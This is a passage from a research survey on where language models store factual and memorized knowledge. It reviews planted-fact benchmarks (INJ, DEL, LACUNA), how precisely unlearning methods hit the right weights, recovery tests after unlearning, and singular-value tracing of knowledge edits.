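The two TriviaQA results provide a control that the experiments on transformer spectra lacked. The model kept 95% of its accuracy when it could read the answer and 83% when it had to remember it, so the removed terms mattered more for recall than for understanding questions. But most factual recall remained after an edit that eliminated nearly all word-for-word recitation, and arithmetic declined at least as much as factual recall, so the removed terms contain several kinds of narrowly used structure, and facts are only one of them.

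Removing small singular values suppressed recitation almost as well as the curvature method. In layer 21 of the same model, it reduced exact completions to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, and it damaged ordinary text prediction slightly less. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it did worse on the quotations, with 39.6% still completed exactly, compared with 27.7% for the curvature method. Merullo and colleagues do not report how removing small singular values affected factual recall.

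The singular directions also separated memorized text from other text less consistently than the curvature directions did. At the input to layer 22, activations along the low-curvature half of the directions were 23.1% stronger for memorized text, while those along the highest-curvature tenth were 26% stronger for other text. Singular vectors showed no such steady ordering, and in the last layer, activations along the largest singular directions were stronger for memorized text, the opposite of what one would expect if small singular values held the memories.

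Neither removal was completely label-free, because Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose the layers. They do not claim to have erased the memorized text, and they expect that further training would restore some of it.

Their results for individual kinds of facts are hard to reconcile with LASER's. Accuracy on the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78%. The frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier OLMo model. Sharma and colleagues had found that accuracy on rare facts improved the most when they removed the small singular components of a late MLP matrix. The two studies used different models, layers and decompositions, so both findings may be correct. Low-curvature terms may store rare facts in OLMo-2, while small singular components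 in GPT-J's last layer may mainly interfere with recalling them. Applying both removals to the same layers of one model, with facts sorted by how often they appear in its training data, would show whether the decomposition explains the difference.

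## Tests on networks where the storage location is known

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows which weights hold a fact, so researchers often check one localization method against another. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that this is circular. Even if activation energy and a gradient score both select the same 50 neurons for a fact about the Eiffel Tower, all 50 might instead regulate the model's confidence in every answer. Ablation would not settle where training stored the fact either.

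A researcher can avoid the problem by choosing the location first. If training can change only a chosen set of weights while the model learns a new fact, whatever the model gained must be in those weights. The rest of the network still handles much of recall, such as recognizing the words of the question, but it already did this before the model learned the fact.

### Sentences injected into chosen neurons

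Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built the first benchmark of this kind, called INJ. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and four models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the MLP output vectors across all layers and fine-tuned only those until the model could reproduce the sentence. They restarted from the original model each time, so every altered model contains one new sentence and a known set of changed neurons.

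They then ran five localization methods on each altered model:

- Activations is the neuron energy defined earlier (activation size times output-vector length), averaged over the sentence.
- Zero-out switches off one neuron at a time and measures how much worse the model predicts the sentence.
- Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as the activations rise from zero to their actual values.
- Slimming learns a mask over the neurons that keeps the sentence predictable while pushing as many mask values as possible toward zero.
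- Hard Concrete does the same, but favors mask values close to 0 or 1.

The table shows each method's recall, the percentage of the changed neurons that it found. For these results, training changed 0.1% of the neurons, and each method could select 0.1%. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so about 307 had changed and each method could select the same number.

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
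|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random choice | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Recall was lower for every method when 1% of the neurons were changed and 1% selected. Hard Concrete found between 30% and 50% of the changed neurons, and the activation score found between 2% and 8%, compared with 1% for random choice. Chang and colleagues suggest that when the set of changed neurons is large, the model may not need all of them. If so, some of the neurons counted as correct hold little of the sentence.

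The paper describes the activation score as the weakest of the five methods. That is true in the two GPT-2 models, but in the two Pythia models the score beat integrated gradients in the test shown here. When each method could select 0.5% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the activation score found 59.5% of the changed neurons and integrated gradients found 39.6%. The 59.5% is far above chance and is the best result for an activation statistic on planted information.

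The score doesn't use the probability of the right answer, but the researchers computed it while the model read the sentence, including the words the model was supposed to recall. This is a reason to be careful with the score, since someone who did not already have the sentence could not have computed it.

The more serious problem is that much of the recall may come from training having lengthened the output vectors. The researchers chose the neurons at random and trained only their output vectors, leaving the keys fixed. In the lowest layer with changed neurons, the activations are therefore exactly what they were before training and contain no information about which neurons changed. In higher layers, they can differ only because the layers below produce different outputs. Training does, however, directly change the length of the output vectors. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and an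 output vector of length 1, and training adds a component of length 3 at right angles, the vector's length becomes 3.16 and the score rises from 2 to 6.3, although the activation is unchanged. In ordinary training every output vector changes, so a long one would not indicate a recently learned fact.

### Deleting text the model had already memorized

A model may store an injected sentence differently from text it saw in its original training. Chang and colleagues therefore added a second benchmark, DEL, which uses passages the models had memorized during that training, including quotations, poems, license terms and contact details. It has 505 passages for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. The true location of these passages is unknown, so the researchers switched off the neurons each method selected and measured how much of the passage the model could still complete. They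 also measured the damage to the other memorized passages.

The next table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when they switched off 0.5% of the neurons in each layer of Pythia-6.9B except the lowest.

| Method | Target passage | Other memorized passages |
|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 26.8 | 8.1 |
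| Random choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The activation score did worse than integrated gradients on both counts, even though it had found more of the planted neurons in the same model. It removed 3.3 points of accuracy from the target for every point lost on other passages, compared with 6.6 for integrated gradients. This fits the suspicion that its success in INJ depended on something that injection, unlike ordinary training, leaves behind.

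None of the methods found neurons that served only one passage. In GPT-2 XL, switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete selected for one mailing address also damaged other addresses, and something similar happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Either the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts, and the benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

Some of the neuron sharing between facts comes from the selection method. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) selected about four neurons per fact, once with gradient attribution and once with raw activation. For two facts with different relations, the sets chosen by attribution shared an average of 0.09 neurons, while those chosen by activation shared 1.92, or nearly half.

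Chang and colleagues also used DEL to compare layers. Using integrated gradients on GPT-2 XL, they switched off either 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers or the same total number in a single layer. Switching off neurons across the layers erased more of the target passage than switching them off in any single layer except the first, where doing so also badly damaged the other passages. A heuristic that returns one layer would miss most of what such a passage depends on.

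### LACUNA: personal data in scattered weights

INJ trains on a single sentence with no other text, which is quite unlike normal training. In LACUNA, which is closer to normal training, Boglioni and colleagues continued training OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary text and profiles of invented people, including details such as email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's license numbers. They divided 1,200 profiles into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, with no overlap. Text about a person changed only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text changed all of them. The masks that selected each group's weights left out the input embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two transformer layers.

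A 5% mask was about the smallest that worked. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorized a usable amount of the personal data, and even with 5% they memorized less than models trained without masks. After training, the researchers kept only profiles that the model could reproduce, and assigned three groups to be forgotten and three to be retained.

Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the masks had left a detectable mark on the weights. A classifier trained to detect shifts in the weight distribution reached an F1 score of 0.485, where random guessing gives 0.438 and perfect classification gives 1. This is as close as LACUNA comes to testing an unsupervised heuristic, and the result is discouraging for anyone hoping to find stored data from the weights alone. But they only wanted to rule out an obvious giveaway, and they didn't search for the best statistic or compare entropy,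 energy or singular values.

Their main experiment tested whether unlearning methods change the weights that hold the data. For each method, they scored every weight by how much it changed, whether the change reversed what the planting had done, and how the change compared with the same method's effect on a model without the planted data. They measured precision with the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget masks scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside them. An AUC of 0.5 means the method targets the right weights no more than others. For each method, they reported the scoring rule with the highest AUC.

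The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1-billion-parameter model. SimNPO trains the model to assign lower probability to the unwanted answers and can change any weight. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change, and AlphaEdit edits the MLPs of layers 4 to 8. The oracle, OracleGrad, is given the forget masks and changes nothing outside them.

| Method | Tokens of forgotten answers still right | Tokens of retained answers right | AUC |
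|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

No method except the oracle reached an AUC above 0.516 for any type of data in either model, though some suppressed the answers very well. In the 7-billion-parameter model, SimNPO left only 0.6% of the tokens of driver's license numbers correct, with an AUC of 0.516. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, by 25 to 31 points depending on the type of data, while the oracle lowered it by at most 1.5.

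To test whether the data was gone, Boglioni and colleagues trained each model briefly on personal data about other people, then asked for the forgotten details up to 200 times. They recovered email addresses for many profiles after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. For phone and license numbers, though, SimNPO resisted recovery as well as the oracle did, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

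These results suggest that changing the right weights makes removal more lasting, but the oracle also uses a different training objective from the other methods. This simple objective raises the model's error on the data to be forgotten and lowers it on the data to be retained. Applying it once to the right weights and once to an equal number of wrong ones would isolate the effect of location.

### What a scattered mask can test

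LACUNA's random masks make the experiment clean, but they store data in an unusual way. Each mask is scattered over individual weights, so every neuron in the masked layers contains a little of every group's data. An output vector with 4,096 weights has about 205 of them in each mask, give or take 14. A heuristic that selects neurons or layers has no right answer to find, because all the masked layers and their neurons hold about the same share.

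The same fact makes an AUC near 0.5 almost unavoidable for AlphaEdit. Its edits change whole matrices in a few directions, so they change weights both inside and outside the masks. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within only the parts of the model that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could change, and the scores were still low. These scores show that the two methods don't follow the masks, but the methods probably wouldn't follow them even if they had identified the best layer.

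A scattered mask also makes stored knowledge harder to find from singular values. Suppose training would normally add one association to a weight matrix, with one input direction and one output direction. If the mask lets through only a random 5% of the entries in that change, just 5% of the remaining change's squared length lies along the original association. The other 95% is spread over many directions and looks like noise. Training can adapt to a mask, so the real figure may differ, but a singular-value test that fails to find a LACUNA mask could still find a fact that training stored without one.

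In early tests of more natural designs, Boglioni and colleagues built masks from whole attention heads and whole MLP neurons, and the models memorized about as much as with scattered masks. *Gradient Routing* (2024) describes the training technique behind both designs and applies it to a 0.7-billion-parameter model, confining what the model learned from 20 virology-related words and word pieces to the first 80 MLP neurons of eight layers. After the researchers removed those neurons and retrained the model on virology text, its loss was still 0.182 higher than before on a biology dataset, compared with 0.032 on general web text. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) assigns each training sequence a few neurons that are active only for that sequence, and finds that memorization builds up there quickly. A statistic that ranks neurons could be checked against the known storage locations in models like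 these.

### Whether the right location makes removal easier

*Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports almost exactly the comparison that LACUNA lacks. The team first used TOFU's facts about fictitious authors in two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They restricted unlearning to the 10% of MLP output vectors that a localization method ranked highest, and compared the results with those for a random 10%. They measured success by the area under the curve of retention against forgetting as unlearning gets stronger, so a higher value means a better trade-off.

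One of the methods was activation energy, the same score that Chang and colleagues had tested. As a guide to unlearning, it did slightly worse than random selection in both models, scoring 0.522 against a random average of 0.529 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.542 against 0.582 in OLMo2-7B-Instruct. MemFlex and WAGLE also did worse than random selection in both models, even though they use gradients and so have much more information.

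The localization methods might have picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues controlled where the facts were stored. They first trained each model on the authors it should remember, then trained it on the authors it should later forget, changing only a random 10% of the output vectors in this second step (about 46,000 in the Llama model). Next they applied unlearning to the second group of authors, changing either those same vectors or an equal number of others. They repeated this with four unlearning methods and five random seeds.

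Knowing the location made no detectable difference. With NPO on the Llama model, for example, changing the planted vectors scored 0.619 and changing the others scored 0.625. Across both models, all four methods and two measures of success, the smallest p-value was 0.31. A further test used a more direct objective, training each MLP layer to give the same output as in the model that had never learned the facts. Changing the wrong vectors reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the right ones.

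Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They studied facts that three models had learned in ordinary training, mainly which sport an athlete plays. Their localization separates the layers that look up a fact from later components that extract and format the answer. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations at each layer, then chose the layers where accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this kind of probing, so there they traced which MLP layers feed the components that write the answer.

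They then changed the answers by fine-tuning either the lookup layers or components chosen by other methods, including causal tracing and random selection. Most of these comparisons used equal numbers of trainable weights. After edits to facts about 16 or 64 athletes, the models edited in the lookup layers gave the new answer to multiple-choice questions more often than the others, by a margin of more than 40%. Retraining these models on the true sports of half the athletes brought back about 20% of the original answers for the other half, compared with as much as 63% for models edited in components chosen by causal tracing.

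A third test used probes to check whether the original answer was still present inside the model, and editing the lookup layers again did best. This evidence is weaker because the researchers had also used probes to choose those layers. The advantage also did not appear in every experiment. Most methods did about equally well when the task was to change every athlete in one sport, and on CounterFact, retraining recovered hardly anything regardless of which components the researchers had edited.

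| Study | Where the facts were | What the researchers compared | Test of removal | Did location matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boglioni and colleagues | Random individual weights, known | The right weights against methods that did not know them | Answers, then training on other people's data | Yes, in most recovery tests |
| Lee and colleagues | Random MLP output vectors, known | The right vectors against equally many others | Answers only, balanced against retention | No detectable difference |
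| Guo and colleagues | Unknown | Lookup layers against other components | New question formats, retraining, probes | Yes, for athletes and partly for CounterFact |

Two differences in design can reconcile these results. Lee and colleagues measured the model's outputs, and a model can stop producing an output for many reasons, as the editing experiments of Hase and colleagues had already shown. They also didn't try to recover the facts. The other two studies did, and most of the effect of location appeared in those recovery tests. Confirming this explanation would require a recovery test on Lee and colleagues' models.

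The studies also vary location in different ways. Lee and colleagues drew the right and wrong vectors at random from the whole model, so both sets were spread over the layers in the same proportions. Their experiment shows that the choice of neurons to change within the same layers hardly matters. Guo and colleagues compared different layers and types of component, and found that this choice matters. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that choosing the right stage of processing is more useful than finding the exact neurons.

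Neither study provides much support for the unsupervised heuristics. Guo and colleagues needed the correct answers to train their probes and trace their components, so their success is not evidence that statistics computed without answers would work.

### Facts planted by editing

Knowledge edits are another kind of planted fact, since the researcher knows which matrix an edit changed. They are the only case where singular value decomposition has had a fair test. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made single edits with ROME and decomposed the edited matrix without using the original weights or the edited fact. They expected the edit to appear among the largest singular components, because it has to be strong enough to override the old answer.

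In GPT-2 XL, the largest component was almost identical in direction to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several of the top components. Removing the largest component restored the original answer for 87% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 5% in Llama 3, where removing the top 15 restored it for 80%.

Youssef and colleagues also report that the method can distinguish edited matrices from unedited ones, so spectra can sometimes identify the matrix that holds a fact. The random-matrix baseline described earlier explains why this works best for edits, which add one strong association in a single step.

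The method becomes less specific when there are several edits. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) notes that one singular component may contain information about more than one fact, so removing it could undo several edits at once. The paper's method therefore shrinks individual entries within the singular vectors.

A researcher who has the model from before the change can subtract its weights to remove most of the background. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) decomposed the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and its base model, and found that the top singular vectors corresponded to newly learned behaviors. In models that had undergone unlearning, activity along these directions identified questions about the erased topic with up to 95.42% accuracy. Like the weight grafting described earlier, this method needs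 a version of the model that lacks the new knowledge.

### A model trained only on invented facts

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) controlled everything the model learned, though they did not plant facts at chosen places. They trained a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters on artificial triples made of number codes instead of words. In the basic version, 120,000 subjects each had six relations, and the object for each relation was drawn at random from 400 possibilities. The model learned about 95% of the triples. The objects were independent of one another, so nothing in the data favored storing one relation near another.

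Causal tracing found nearly identical profiles for the six relations, which is evidence against facts with different relations being stored in different layers. Tracing pointed to the first MLP layer at the subject's position, which was also the best layer for ROME edits. With ordinary fine-tuning, however, the last layers were as good as that layer for making the edit and better for preserving the other facts. The best layer to edit therefore depended on the editing method, even in a network without the complications of natural language and shared words.

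Behemoth also includes a small test of a spectral statistic. Iofinova and Alistarh made edits by fine-tuning the whole model, then counted the singular directions that accounted for 95% of the change in each weight matrix. A single edit used fewer than 40 of 256 directions. Ten edits used many more, although a low-rank update with 64 directions could make the same ten edits. The spectrum of one successful change was therefore a poor guide to how many directions the edits required.

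In a further experiment with two relations, the answer to one always determined the answer to the other. When the researchers fine-tuned all the weights to make the model forget the first relation, it still answered almost every question about the second. The information had evidently survived, even though the model no longer gave it when asked directly. LACUNA's recovery tests showed the same thing, but in this experiment the training data was fully known.

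### The missing comparison of the statistics

No published study appears to have compared entropy, variance, energy and singular value spectra side by side, either on planted facts or on edit success. The tests above cover an activation score, a classifier on weight distributions and the decomposition of edited matrices, and each used different models and a different measure of success.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that work together on many prompts. For each of 10 million prompts, they scored every neuron by its activation times the gradient of the model's own top prediction, then grouped neurons that often scored highly together. They tested each group by removing it, and by keeping it while removing most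 other MLP neurons in the same layers. One group of six neurons makes the model choose a word beginning with a vowel after "an". Groups of up to 128 neurons accounted for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts.

They also compared their score with other ways of scoring neurons and with random baselines. The examples they describe are mostly grammar, formatting, copying and arithmetic, so even if one score clearly did best, that would not show which score is best for facts.

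Their main score uses a gradient but no correct answer, because it takes the model's own prediction as the target. It is therefore an unsupervised heuristic as defined here, but unlike entropy, energy and variance, it measures influence on the output. In their arithmetic test, its top 40 neurons included between 61% and 93% of those that an earlier study had identified using correct answers. This result compares one method with another, so it has the circularity that planted facts are meant to avoid, but it suggests that an auditor without answers need not rely on activation size.

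Researchers could use INJ to test such a score, as well as variance or consistency across prompts, with little extra work, since it already records which neurons training changed. Matrix entropy and singular value spectra need a different design because they describe whole layers or matrices, while INJ and LACUNA both spread the planted weights over nearly the entire network. Testing whether a dip in entropy or an unusual spectrum marks the layer that holds a fact would require training models in which each fact is confined to a single layer, and varying which layer that is.
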